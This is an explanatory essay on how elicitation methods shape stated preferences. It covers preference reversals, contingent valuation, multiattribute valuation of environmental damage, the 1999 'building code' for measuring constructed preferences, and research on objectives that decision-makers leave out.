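# The building-code approach to measuring constructed preferences

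## Why do people's stated preferences depend on how they are asked?

Economists and psychologists use "preference" to mean an ordering, such as ranking the train above the bus. Researchers, doctors, companies and governments can learn what people prefer by watching what they choose or by asking them. Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to state a preference or a value, from a one-line survey question to a long interview. Governments rely on it most for goods that have no market price. For example, an agency that wants to compare the benefits of cleaner air with the costs may ask a sample of residents for their willingness to pay, which is the most money they say they would give up to obtain it.

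The agency can accept the answers as given only if residents already hold a value for cleaner air and the question reveals it without changing it. The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Knowing What You Want*, called the belief in such well-defined values "an article of faith" among students of judgement. Someone who holds that belief would treat a method of asking as a neutral instrument, like a thermometer.

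Experiments since about 1970 indicate that people often have no ready answer when asked what they prefer. They form one as they respond, and both the wording of the question and the form of the reply affect it. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference. In 1999 the decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade argued that if the method of asking helps to build the answer, then methods need design rules, much as houses do. They called their rules a building code. The evidence that made a code seem necessary began with experiments on small bets.

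### Two bets and two ways of asking

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed students pairs of gambles like this one:

- The P bet gives a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1.
- The $ bet gives a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

The P bet is almost certain to win, while the $ bet has a bigger prize. Over many plays, they are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94 per play. Students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and were told to imagine owning a ticket for each and name the lowest price at which they would sell it. Choosing and pricing are two response modes, or forms an answer can take. A student who would rather play the P bet should ask a higher price for it than for the $ bet.

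Of the 173 students in the first experiment, 127 put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. This pattern is the classic preference reversal. The opposite reversal, choosing the $ bet but pricing the P bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

Carelessness cannot explain a result this lopsided. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a model in which each person has one true ranking and sometimes misreports it. Its best fit to the data required the two kinds of reversal to be equally common, but the predicted reversal made up 42.5% of all responses and the opposite one 3.1%. The students were not indifferent between the bets either, since they rated the strength of their choices just as high when they went on to reverse them as when they did not.

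The rule that these students broke is procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking produce the same order of preference. A little notation makes the break exact. Write H for the bet with the high chance of winning, L for the long shot, and C(H) and C(L) for the prices a person sets on them. If procedure invariance holds, the person is indifferent between a bet and its price. A reversal means preferring H to L while setting C(L) above C(H). Putting these together, with ≻ for "is preferred to" and ∼ for "is as good as":

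C(H) ∼ H ≻ L ∼ C(L) > C(H)

The chain begins and ends with the same sum of money, so it implies that the sum is better than itself. This could happen because people's preferences are circular or because the two response modes don't measure the same preference. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reports an experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman that separated these explanations. Circular preferences accounted for 10% of the reversal patterns, and failures of procedure invariance accounted for the other 90%. By far the largest source of these failures was that people overpriced the long shot. When offered a choice between the bet and the price they had put on it, they would take the money.

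Lichtenstein and Slovic had already suggested why. Someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount to win, the obvious number, and adjusts downwards. The P bet needs only a small adjustment, from $4 to a little under $4. The price of the $ bet should fall from $16 to about $4, but people stop too soon; selling prices for the $ bets averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth. A choice between two bets has no such starting number, and the chance of winning counts for more when people choose.

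Slovic and later colleagues widened this into a compatibility hypothesis, that people give more weight to a feature of an option when it is in the same units as their answer. Dollar prizes should therefore count for more when people state a price in dollars. When the researchers replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as a week's pass to the local cinemas, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. That is a substantial drop, but it leaves many reversals for some other mechanism to explain.

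In an interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available, a student from the 1971 work chose the safer of two bets three times out of three. Yet he priced that bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. This leaves him open to what economists call a money pump. The experimenter sells him the long shot for 550 points, lets him swap it for the safer bet he says he prefers, and buys that bet back for 400. He has then lost 150 points and holds neither bet, so the cycle can be repeated.

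In one experiment, 14 men played the bets for real money, under a pricing rule meant to make honest pricing the best strategy. Six of them always reversed and five sometimes did. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the men and pressed them to make their answers consistent. Six agreed after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about the money pump. Two refused to change anything and insisted that both answers reflected how they felt.

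### From casinos to hospitals

Undergraduates in a laboratory might not have been trying very hard, so Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment in Las Vegas, where gamblers staked chips worth 25 cents each. Slovic reports that for one typical pair of bets, 87% of those who chose the bet more likely to win set a higher selling price on the long shot.

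In 1979, two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, tried to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They listed 13 possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists and might have made people behave oddly. They designed controls to address these objections, but the preference reversals still occurred.

Preference reversals also occur in choices that don't involve gambling. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, asked people to compare improvements in air quality with improvements in consumer goods. The consumer goods did relatively well when people stated how much they would pay for each improvement, but cleaner air did better when people said which of the two was more valuable. An agency could thus unintentionally bias its findings for or against the environment by choosing one of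 two reasonable questions.

Such effects can be large. *Making Better Decisions* (Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein, 2005) describes an experiment that asked people what they would pay to be rid of one migraine. Respondents who saw no other number offered $10. Others first had to compare their price with an arbitrary figure, known as an anchor. Their average offer was $3.20 after an anchor of $1.90 and more than five times as much, $17.80, after an anchor of $19.

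Johnson and colleagues were more concerned with medicine, where a similar instability can reach the operating theatre. A decision analyst who is helping a patient choose a treatment needs to know how good or bad each possible state of health would be for that patient. The analyst combines those values with the odds of each outcome, and a formal model then recommends a treatment. There are three common ways of getting the values:

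- A rating scale asks the patient to place each health state between death and perfect health.
- A time tradeoff asks how many years in the health state the patient would swap for a shorter life in perfect health.
- A standard gamble asks how much risk the patient would accept for a chance of full health.

Johnson and colleagues cite two studies that used two of these methods on the same people. Elkin and colleagues (2004) used the rating scale and the time tradeoff with 63 men aged 55 to 75 to decide between surgery and watchful waiting for prostate cancer. The two methods led to different recommendations for between 21% and 52% of the men, depending on the cancer severity assumed in the model. Read and colleagues (1984) compared the rating scale with the standard gamble in 60 physicians, for choosing between surgery and drugs for coronary heart disease. The recommended treatment differed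 between the methods for 60% of them.

Only 2 of the 63 men ranked the health states identically under the standard gamble and the time tradeoff. This is a strict test, since one swapped pair is enough to spoil a match, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that each man had a settled ranking before he was asked. The two methods could produce different numbers even if a patient's values were perfectly firm, because a standard gamble also reflects his attitude to risk and a time tradeoff reflects how he feels about years far in the future. But those differences should stretch or compress the scale without changing the order of the states.

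### What is there to measure?

Researchers who accept all these results still disagree about what people have in mind before they are asked. Slovic illustrates the possible views with a baseball joke from Tversky and Thaler. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, and a second calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic sides with the third, whose view implies that preferences don't exist until people are asked for them.

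Baruch Fischhoff's *Value Elicitation* (1991) describes a range of assumptions about how fully formed people's values are. At one end, people are assumed to have articulated values, meaning they have already formed opinions on most of the questions a researcher might ask, so the researcher's task is to word each question well. At the other end, they are assumed to have only basic values, such as caring about their children's health or disliking waste, and must derive an answer to any particular question from those. Most real cases fall in between.

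The distinction between articulated and basic values matters because an answer constructed on the spot can still reflect values the person already holds. A resident who has never thought about a wetland may care about birds, floods and taxes, and can work out a value for the wetland from those concerns, well or badly. A researcher who expects articulated values may read too much into a snap reply, and one who expects only basic values may lecture people who already knew what they thought.

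Plott, whose attempt with Grether to get rid of the reversals had failed, took a different view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have coherent preferences but need to find out what they are. In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Sugden (2024) sets out the argument that many biases can sway behaviour in an unfamiliar task, but that with enough experience and enough at stake, people arrive at considered choices that reflect stable underlying preferences. Preference reversals would then be errors due to inexperience. *Preference Discovery*, a later paper, applies the idea to ordinary tastes, since people may not know whether they like something until they have tried it.

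This view has real support. Slovic notes that two teams, Chu and Chu in 1990 and Cox and Grether in 1994, did finally eliminate preference reversals, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But in experiments that Sugden and several co-authors ran in the following years, violations of standard theory often persisted even when people had repeated, paid experience of the task, sometimes in a market. One of these studies, on preference reversal itself, led Sugden and his co-authors to doubt that repeated markets reveal anomaly-free preferences in general.

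It is also unclear what a success would prove. People will learn to be consistent in a market that fines them for inconsistency, whether they are uncovering an old preference or building a new one, and the final prices look the same in both cases. Sugden reports that Kahneman objected to Plott's method of keeping the rational model for the cases it fitted and using psychology only to explain the failures. Kahneman thought this was like studying optical illusions while treating accurate vision as self-explanatory. The dispute hardly matters for many decisions, such as how to treat prostate cancer, because people can't practice them repeatedly.

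In the first paper in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), the economists Richard Carson, Theodore Groves and Mark Machina argue that many supposed anomalies are sensible responses to the incentives a question creates. They call a survey question consequential if respondents think their answers might influence what an agency does and they care about the outcome. Respondents should then answer in whatever way serves them best. If either condition fails, every answer has the same effect on the respondent, so economic theory makes no prediction about what anyone will say.

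Suppose cleaning up a lake would cost each household $30 in compulsory tax, and the clean-up is worth $50 to one resident and $20 to another. If a survey has them vote yes or no on the clean-up at $30, both have a reason to answer honestly, so the first votes yes and the second votes no.

Suppose the survey instead asks for the most each resident would pay. The second resident does best to say zero, because any positive figure strengthens the case for a project that would cost them more than it is worth to them. If the first resident suspects that the agency will charge more to whoever claims to value the lake most, and guesses that it only wants to count how many people would pay at least $30, their best reply is $30. The average stated value is then $15, although the true average is $35 and both residents know exactly what the lake is worth to them.

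In surveys, yes-or-no questions tend to yield higher values than open-ended ones, which get many answers of zero. Carson, Groves and Machina conclude that when theory predicts such a gap, finding it is a sign that respondents took the question seriously.

This is a strong argument about surveys on public goods, and anyone citing a gap between two survey formats as proof that preferences are constructed has to address it first. It explains the other cases much less well. The men in the prostate study had no evident reason to rank their health states one way on a rating scale and another way in a time tradeoff, and the gamblers who reversed their preferences exposed themselves to a loss. Carson, Groves and Machina list preference reversals among the anomalies that experimenters have reproduced outside surveys. But they also point out that pricing rules like those in the 1971 experiment with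 real money reward honesty only in people who obey expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, so that experiment is a slightly less clean test than it first appears.

### Where construction is most likely

Still, people do not build every preference from scratch. Someone who has drunk coffee every morning for twenty years already knows they like it, and clever wording will not persuade them that they prefer tea. Fischhoff listed conditions under which people are likely to have an articulated value already. It helps if the matter is familiar and affects them personally, if they have heard others discuss it, if its consequences are few and similar in kind, and if the question comes in a form they know.

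The way a question is asked affects people's answers more when the good is unfamiliar, the tradeoff is hard, or the scale is unfamiliar. With an unfamiliar good, people have no past choices to consult. A hard tradeoff, such as months of life against months of pain, involves two things they care about but may never have had to weigh against each other. An unfamiliar scale is the easiest of the three to overlook. Most people who get migraines know well what a migraine is like, but very few have ever had to put a price on one, so an arbitrary figure such as $19 can influence their answer. *The construction of preference* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) adds conditions that have more to do with the occasion than with the good, such as time pressure and the complexity of the task.

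Contingent valuation, the survey method that asks people what they would pay for a good with no market price, tends to combine all three difficulties. Economists have used it to value wetlands, groundwater and forest wildlife. A typical respondent has never bought any of these, and must trade them off against household spending and answer in dollars. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued in *Valuing Environmental Resources* that asking for a single sum under these conditions makes unrealistic mental demands on people.

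## What does the building code require?

The building code grew out of the practical problem of putting a price on a polluted lake or river. CERCLA, an American law, makes polluters pay for the damage they do to natural resources. In 1989 a federal appeals court gave surveys the same standing as evidence from people's behaviour in estimating that damage, and allowed the estimates to include a lake's value to people who never use it. Gregory and colleagues agreed that the law needed such figures but thought a single question about willingness to pay was a poor way to get them. In 1993 they proposed another method and a different role for the survey designer.

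### Architects instead of archaeologists

People can care strongly about a lake without having a sum of money in mind for it. Gregory and colleagues thought the link between values and money is weaker for cars than for groceries, weaker still for houses, and may not exist for clean water or wilderness.

An experiment that Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff published in 1979 shows how little a dollar figure can mean. For each of 34 causes of death, they asked people how many times greater or smaller the loss to society from a single death was than a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. The two groups gave nearly identical multipliers, though the second group's would have been a hundred times as large if people had known what each death was worth in dollars. An alcohol-related death, for example, averaged 0.91 of the standard in the first group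 and 0.89 in the second, which makes it worth either $910,000 or $8,900. The groups agreed closely on how the causes compared with each other, so people were hardly answering at random, and they seem to have had values that weren't in dollars.

Anyone who asks people for a dollar value in such a case is helping to create the answer. Gregory and colleagues concluded that survey designers should work like architects, building "a defensible expression of value", and stop working like archaeologists, who uncover what is already there.

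It is harder to say when an architect of this kind has done good work. Economists would like to check a survey method against market prices, but these goods have none. They can compare surveys with indirect methods, such as estimates from what visitors spend on travel, and the results had agreed to within about 50% in either direction. But survey values also shifted with the response mode, as the air-quality experiments had shown. On the architect's view there is no correct figure to match anyway, since the figure doesn't exist until someone asks. So the 1993 paper sets out five criteria for judging the procedure:

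- The method should cover every kind of value at stake. A lake can matter for its beauty, its wildlife and the jobs that depend on it, and a single question leaves respondents to think of all this for themselves.
- Few people should refuse to answer. In one study of air quality, 35% of respondents either refused to name a sum or answered zero while expressing strong values for cleaner air on other scales.
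- The method should exclude considerations that have no bearing on the decision. Under CERCLA, the value of a damaged habitat does not depend on who damaged it, but people may well give a different figure if the culprit is a chemical company they detest.
- The public should supply the values and experts the facts, so that nobody has to understand the chemistry of a pollutant in order to say how much they mind dead fish.
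- The researcher should ask the right question.

The usual questions fail that last criterion. Suppose a factory discharges pollutants into a lake and nobody can fully repair the damage. Asking residents what they would pay to undo it treats them as buyers of something they arguably own already. It also limits their answers to what they can afford, although the factory has to pay. Asking how much compensation they would accept avoids both problems, but residents then have no reason to limit the sum they name, since their answer can't change the damage. Researchers usually fell back on willingness to pay, sometimes with an apology. Gregory and colleagues preferred to ask how valuable the lake is and let courts and voters decide who pays.

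### Taking the lake apart

Their method divides the lake's value into parts, measures each part and adds them up. It comes from multiattribute utility theory, the branch of decision analysis that sets out when numbers can represent a person's preferences among options with many features.

The analyst first finds out what people value about the lake. In an ordinary survey, the experts who write the questionnaire decide this. Here the analyst brings together three to ten groups, each made up of three to seven people with a common interest. One group might come from an environmental organisation and another from the local Chamber of Commerce. Experts describe the lake before and after the pollution, and the groups say why the changes matter to them. The death of many fish could mean ugly beaches, a loss of genetic diversity and fewer fishing jobs. The analyst arranges these attributes in a tree,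 from broad ones such as scenic beauty down to countable ones such as dead fish per acre of beach. The goal is a single tree that every group accepts as complete.

Each group then puts every measure on a scale from 0 to 100. The scale must cover every outcome that could reasonably happen. To weight the attributes, the group compares whole scales. Few people could say whether beauty matters more than jobs in general, but they have a better chance of saying whether it would be worse for the beaches to go from clean to their worst plausible state or for the fishing industry to suffer its worst plausible decline. Weights obtained this way are called swing weights. The analyst also checks that the weights are consistent. If a group says that the full range of scale A matters twice as much as that of B, and B four times as much as C, then A should matter eight times as much as C, and the analyst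 asks whether the group believes that.

The simplest way to combine the answers is to multiply each score by its weight and add the results. With u for the scores and w for the weights, the total is:

V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Suppose a spill spoils beaches, hurts commercial fishing and reduces genetic diversity. On one group's scales, where 0 means no harm and 100 the worst plausible harm, the spill scores 50, 25 and 100, based on the experts' findings. If the group's weights are 8, 4 and 1, as in the check above, the total is 8 × 50 + 4 × 25 + 1 × 100 = 600 units. These units have no meaning outside the model, so the analyst needs to know the dollar value of at least one of the harms. If the fishery's accounts show a loss of $2 million, the 100 units for fishing are worth $2 million. Each unit is therefore worth $20,000, and the whole spill comes to $12 million, without any member of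 the group having to say what the lake is worth in dollars.

The analyst finishes by varying the scores and weights to see how much the answer changes. In this example it changes a lot. A second group that thinks spoiled beaches matter no more than lost fishing would have weights of 4, 4 and 1, and its bill would be $8 million. The answer is just as sensitive to the conversion to dollars. If the fishery lost only $1 million, both bills would fall by half. Gregory and colleagues therefore advise finding several parts of the model where the price is known, such as the fall in house prices along the shore.

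Adding up the values of the attributes works only if each attribute's value does not depend on the levels of the others. For example, clean sand may be worth less next to water unsafe for swimming, which would make the simple sum wrong. The analyst has to keep probing for such dependencies, which can also point to an attribute that nobody has mentioned.

The method should make people more sensitive to quantity. Kahneman and Knetsch found that residents of Toronto would pay almost as much to maintain fishing in a small area of Ontario as in the whole province. Someone who has to score 2,000 dead fish and 4,000 dead fish separately, on the same scale, is unlikely to give them the same number.

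The paper acknowledges several drawbacks. As far as its authors knew, nobody had yet used the method to value an environmental resource. The first studies might cost more than ordinary surveys, and they could not say how much later studies would cost. The analyst has to work with every group from start to finish, and few people had the skill to do this. Some members of the public find it repugnant to put numbers on such things, and some groups might stay away for strategic reasons or because they distrust the agency. The method would also affect the values people expressed, in ways the authors could not predict. They responded that the analyst would record each step, so anyone could see what respondents had and had not taken into account.

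Another drawback is that the method uses fewer than 100 people, chosen for their interests, while an ordinary survey asks hundreds or thousands chosen at random. A court would learn a good deal about what those people thought but little about how common their views were. When the groups' totals differ, the analyst also goes back to ask whether each group could accept small changes that would bring the totals closer. That may clear up a misunderstanding, but it also means the analyst helps produce the agreement.

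### The code of 1999

Payne had commented on a draft of the 1993 paper. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) later applied the architect's view to preference measurement in general. It described faults that can arise while people construct a preference and offered guidelines to reduce them. The journal published two commentaries on it, *Defensible Preferences and the Public* (1999) by Schwarz and *Commentary on "Measuring Constructed Preferences"* (1999) by Gregory, the lead author of the 1993 paper.

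The code divides the construction of a preference into eight stages, each with several problems and their remedies, according to Julie Hewitt of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who discussed the paper at a workshop in 2000. Her remarks, in the proceedings from the Environmental Law Institute, focus on points she questioned or wanted to qualify and skip the problems where she largely agreed with the solution.

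One practical reason to work in stages is that a person who never thinks of an objective cannot give it any weight later, so a remedy has to come at or before the point where the fault enters. Payne and colleagues, quoted in Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), warned that people may tackle the wrong problem because they start from options or objectives that are not the ones they would care about most if they thought it over. Someone with two job offers might compare salary and title because the offer letters mention them, and remember only after moving that they had wanted to live near their parents. The remedy is to have people consider their objectives before they judge the options, as the groups at the lake did.

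Another fault is the myopic decision frame, in which people look at one good as if nothing else had a claim on their money. A typical sign is that the sum people would pay for two programmes together is smaller than the two sums they would pay for each alone. With WTP for willingness to pay:

WTP(A + B) < WTP(A) + WTP(B)

Hewitt doubted that this is always a fault. A person who would pay 10 for one programme, 15 for another and 22 for both may expect a discount because running the two together could be cheaper.

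Payne, Schkade and others examined the problem in a study that Payne presented at the same workshop. A government panel had advised researchers to remind people of their budgets and of other things they could buy. Payne and his colleagues went further and asked people to value five environmental programmes, which would clear the air at the Grand Canyon, protect migratory birds, protect salmon, prevent oil spills and return the red wolf to the Great Smoky Mountains. They told everyone at the start that there would be five programmes and varied the order at random.

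The Environmental Law Institute proceedings report that people valued a programme much more highly when it came first than when it came later. Nearly all of the drop came between the first and second places. It occurred even when people knew that four more programmes were coming, so Payne concluded that people have to assign a value to something before the limits of their budget become real to them. Researchers who want respondents to take account of those limits might have them value some other good first.

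This guideline is useful, but the same study shows that it is hard to apply. The order of the questions also affected the total for all five programmes, although economic theory predicts that budget effects should have evened out by the end. People who valued oil spills first and wolves second went on to give the air, the birds and the salmon much higher values than people who valued wolves first and oil spills second. Their first figure acted as an anchor for the rest. A practice question may therefore correct the myopia but introduce an anchor, and the researcher's choice of practice good influences the result. Hewitt pointed out that agencies could now get a lower value by asking about other goods first and, by implication, could also get a higher one. She also asked why anyone should think the later values were closer to the truth.

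The code also calls for manipulation checks, which are questions that test whether the information in a survey had its intended effect on respondents. Payne's team checked that people had understood the description of each programme. Hewitt thought such checks would need careful construction because Carson, Groves and Machina argue that people respond to what they believe a survey will lead to. A respondent may pass a memory test by correctly repeating that a programme would save 4,000 birds, but still not believe that it would save any. That person has no reason to offer more for 4,000 birds than for 2,000.

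Sometimes people understand the options and the question but have no practice in making the tradeoff. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* (2013) describes a first attempt to apply the code to such cases. Two oyster habitat managers trained on unrelated tasks and a familiar decision before they weighed the attributes of the real decision.

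The table follows an answer from the first question to the final figure. It combines guidelines from the 1999 code with remedies from the 1993 method and Payne's later study.

| Point in the process | Fault | Remedy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what matters | People use objectives that they would not put first on reflection | Consider objectives before judging the options | Payne and colleagues; Gregory and colleagues |
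| Setting the scope | People value one good as if nothing else competed for their money | Value another good first | Payne's study, in the Environmental Law Institute proceedings |
| Taking in the information | People miss or misread the description | Use manipulation checks | Payne and colleagues |
| Weighing the attributes | People simplify and leave some attributes out | Score each attribute separately and use swing weights | Gregory and colleagues |
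| Stating a sum of money | The figure has no firm link to what people value | Convert to dollars at the end, using several known prices | Gregory and colleagues |
| Checking the result | Separate judgements do not fit together | Cross-check the weights and recalculate with different ones | Gregory and colleagues |

### Design and prediction

Whether a researcher should apply these remedies depends on how the answer will be used. Payne and colleagues distinguish design, where the aim is to build values that should guide a decision, such as a patient's choice of treatment, from prediction, where the aim is to forecast what people will actually choose.

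Payne's workshop talk suggests a simple way to see why this changes the code. He described an answer to a valuation question as the product of three things:

answer = stable values + effects of the task + random error

Task effects include those of wording, response mode and question order. Payne argued that for unfamiliar environmental goods, these effects are often at least as large as the other two components. A designer wants to keep them from distorting the answer, but a forecaster also has to consider that the real choice is a task with its own effects. A good forecast includes how the particular ballot paper or store shelf will influence people.

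Suppose a charity plans to post an appeal for the red wolf programme alone and wants to know how much money it will raise. The charity should ask people about wolves alone, leaving the myopic frame in place, because the people who open the letter will not have valued the other four programmes first. An agency that has to divide a budget among all five programmes should have people value the others too, because it wants them to take the competing claims into account. The charity would probably underestimate donations if it had people value all five programmes, and the agency would overvalue whichever programme it asked about if it asked about only one.

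Which attributes to exclude also depends on the survey's purpose. Gregory and colleagues noted that a survey meant to predict a public vote on a project should include anything that will affect how people vote. Anger at the company that caused a spill therefore belongs in a forecast of that vote, but including it is an error in a study for a court assessing damages under CERCLA.

A forecaster should match the conditions under which people will make the real choice, even if that means helping them think it through. If patients will go through a careful interview before they choose a treatment, a forecaster predicting their choices should put people through a similar interview.

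Johnson and colleagues argue that doctors should move from measuring patients' preferences towards using settings designed to help patients construct them well. Where strong evidence favours one treatment for most people, they suggest making it the default and leaving patients free to choose another.

The two purposes also differ in how to tell whether the work succeeded. A forecaster can wait and count the votes or the donations. If a patient builds a careful set of values in an interview and later acts against them, it isn't clear whether the interview or the later choice was at fault. Design also requires some forecasting. Hewitt highlighted a point near the end of the 1999 paper, that constructed preferences are really preferences about the future, which people predict badly. She compared this to people who resolve to do more good deeds and give up bad habits, then struggle to keep their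 resolutions.

### How far the comparison with buildings holds

A building code sets minimum standards for things such as wiring, fire exits and the load a floor must bear. It leaves the design to the architect, so a brick cottage and a glass tower can both meet it. If the comparison holds, a code for elicitation should rule out bad procedures without picking out a single right one. Two sound studies could then value the same lake at $8 million and $12 million, and the code would offer no way to choose between them. A court that needs one figure may find this unsatisfactory, but it follows from the idea that preferences are constructed, since the archaeologist would be the better model if there were one correct figure to uncover.

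The comparison also requires people to have some stable values, since otherwise an analyst could construct any preference. Payne's study offers some evidence of such values, because people valued preventing oil spills more than the other programmes however the researchers asked. Questions about attitudes, such as how serious a problem is, separated the five programmes better than willingness to pay did. Payne suggested that researchers might ask people only how important different goods are relative to each other, and convert the answers to dollars by other means. This is close to what Gregory and colleagues had proposed for the lake.

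A builder needs approval from an official who did not design the house, but in elicitation the analyst usually picks the attributes, words the questions and then decides whether the answers are good enough. Payne and colleagues mention the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea that some expressions of preference deserve more respect than others. Hewitt was relieved that they did not pursue the idea, because researchers would have to judge which expressions deserve more respect, and their judgements vary in quality too. She was nervous about survey designers who drop a question because the answers "didn't make sense". If researchers need a survey to learn how people value something, they can hardly be sure beforehand which answers are sensible. Outsiders can look for such decisions in a full record of the procedure and compare the procedure with professional guidance. For example, *Contemporary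 Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, by Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, recommends best practices for surveys that inform public decisions, but it gives no official the power to reject a survey.

A more basic difference is that everyone can see when a house has fallen down, so engineers can learn from collapses and revise their codes. But there is no agreed way to tell when a preference has failed. Contradictory answers are a warning, but a person who has forgotten an important objective can still answer consistently. A change of mind is not a reliable sign of failure either. Simon (2008) reports findings which suggest that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, without committing themselves to the same preferences later. If so, a preference, unlike a house, may do its job well without lasting beyond one decision.

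It is also unclear whom the code should protect. Hewitt began to say that building codes protect householders and that a code for surveys would protect someone too, but she broke off, wondering whether she was pushing the analogy too far. The people who will live in a house obviously want it to be safe, but a study of a polluted lake affects the respondents, the company that will pay, the taxpayers who may have to cover the rest, and the people who will use the lake in future. If one analyst chooses a practice question that lowers the final figure and another chooses one that raises it, both can say they followed the guideline, but the company will prefer the lower figure.

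## Does breaking a choice into attributes improve the preference or change it?

Several remedies in the building code involve breaking a choice into attributes, as the groups did for the polluted lake. One person can do the same when choosing a job or a medical treatment. The exercise helps people remember goals they would otherwise have left out. But the way they divide up their concerns also affects which option they prefer, even when the options stay the same.

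### From a list of goals to a number

Suppose someone has two job offers. The procedure has five steps:

1. She lists her objectives, the things she wants to achieve. Here they are a good income, a short journey and interesting work.
2. She turns each objective into an attribute with a worst and a best level. Salaries run from €40,000 to €50,000, journeys from 60 minutes to 10, and the work from dull to absorbing.
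3. She scores each offer on each attribute, from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best.
4. She judges the swing weights.
5. She multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.

To judge the swing weights, she imagines a job with the worst level of every attribute: €40,000 a year, an hour's journey and dull work. She then picks the attribute she would most like to raise to its best level. If she picks salary, that improvement gets 100 points. If cutting the journey to 10 minutes would be worth 60% as much to her and making the work absorbing 40% as much, those improvements get 60 and 40 points. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for salary, 0.3 for the journey and 0.2 for the work.

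A question about how important an attribute is needs to specify the levels being compared. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives the example of a job-seeker who says salary matters most but would not take an otherwise worse job for an extra 10 Finnish marks.

Write xᵢ for an option's level on attribute i, vᵢ(xᵢ) for its score and wᵢ for the weight. The value of the option is:

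V(x) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ), where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

This is the additive value model, the same kind of sum used for the lake's total, except that the weights now add up to 1. Say the first job pays €48,000 with a 50-minute journey, the second pays €43,000 with a 15-minute journey, and the work in both is halfway up the scale. If scores rise evenly along each range, the first job is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.56, and the second is worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.52.

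As with the lake, the attributes must be independent of each other. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, give two conditions. Mutual preferential independence means her preferences over any group of attributes do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. For example, the salary she would give up for a shorter journey must not depend on how interesting the work is. Difference independence means a given improvement in one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others.

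Both conditions fail if the jobs also differ in how many days she has to be in the office, because a short journey is worth far more to someone who makes it five days a week than to someone who makes it once. She could fix this by replacing the two attributes with one, hours of travel per week. Pöyhönen notes that the independence assumption often fails in practice and that analysts mostly don't check it.

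### Objectives that people leave out

If someone forgets an objective, the weights on the others grow to fill the gap. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) measured how much people forget. In the first study, MBA students imagined that they had yet to choose a business school and listed every objective relevant to the choice. They then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of 28, and marked which of these matched something they had written. The 62 students who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 objectives on average. They had listed only 6.0 of these themselves and recognised the other 7.6 on the master list.

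Many of the missing objectives were important. Of these students, 71% had left out at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest, and 10% had left out the top one. Students may rank an objective too high because they remember thinking of it, so the second study, with 70 executive MBA students, put a week between the list and the ranking. This time 35% had left out their top objective.

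Students still missed many of their objectives when they had more time to think. In the third study, 28 students looking for a summer internship had a week to consider their objectives and could ask other people for ideas. They missed an average of 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. On a scale from 1 to 9, they gave the missed objectives an average rating of 6.8, and the ones they had thought of 7.4.

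Keeney had found the same problem at Seagate, a maker of disk drives. He interviewed 12 executives about what the firm's new software company should achieve, prompted them with categories and let them revise their lists. The group later agreed that the combined list of 39 objectives described what the company wanted, but the average executive had named only 36% of them.

But a master list might create objectives as well as reveal them, because ticking a box is easy. Bond and colleagues added an extra objective, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings, and it averaged only 2.9. The low rating shows that the students were paying attention, but it doesn't prove they had the other goals before they saw the list. Some of the items also overlap. The internship list included improving one's CV, becoming more attractive to employers and working at a respected company, and a student might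 see all three as routes to the same job. If so, counting two of them as forgotten when the student wrote down the third overstates how much the student missed.

Bond and colleagues also say they have no direct evidence that people who omit objectives make worse decisions. Their results are a good reason to prompt people with possible objectives, but a weaker reason to include every objective people then tick in an additive model.

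### Which prompts help

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for the causes of these omissions and tested some remedies. They first sorted the objectives from the 2008 studies into four categories and found that people tended to concentrate on one category and neglect others. In the first business school study, students thought of 2.60 objectives on average in their best category and 0.58 in their worst. If they had covered the categories evenly, the expected figures would have been 1.84 and 1.36.

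Giving students examples to help them list their objectives made them miss more. Students who saw four sample objectives before writing their own later recognised 10.8 missed objectives on the master list, while students without any help recognised 7.9. The examples may have kept their attention on similar goals.

A second attempt worked better if people had reason to think they had missed something. In the largest experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.39 objectives for choosing an internship and then received one of six prompts. Five of the prompts began by warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt.

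| Prompt for the second attempt | Average number of objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add any that are missing | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any others | 2.77 |
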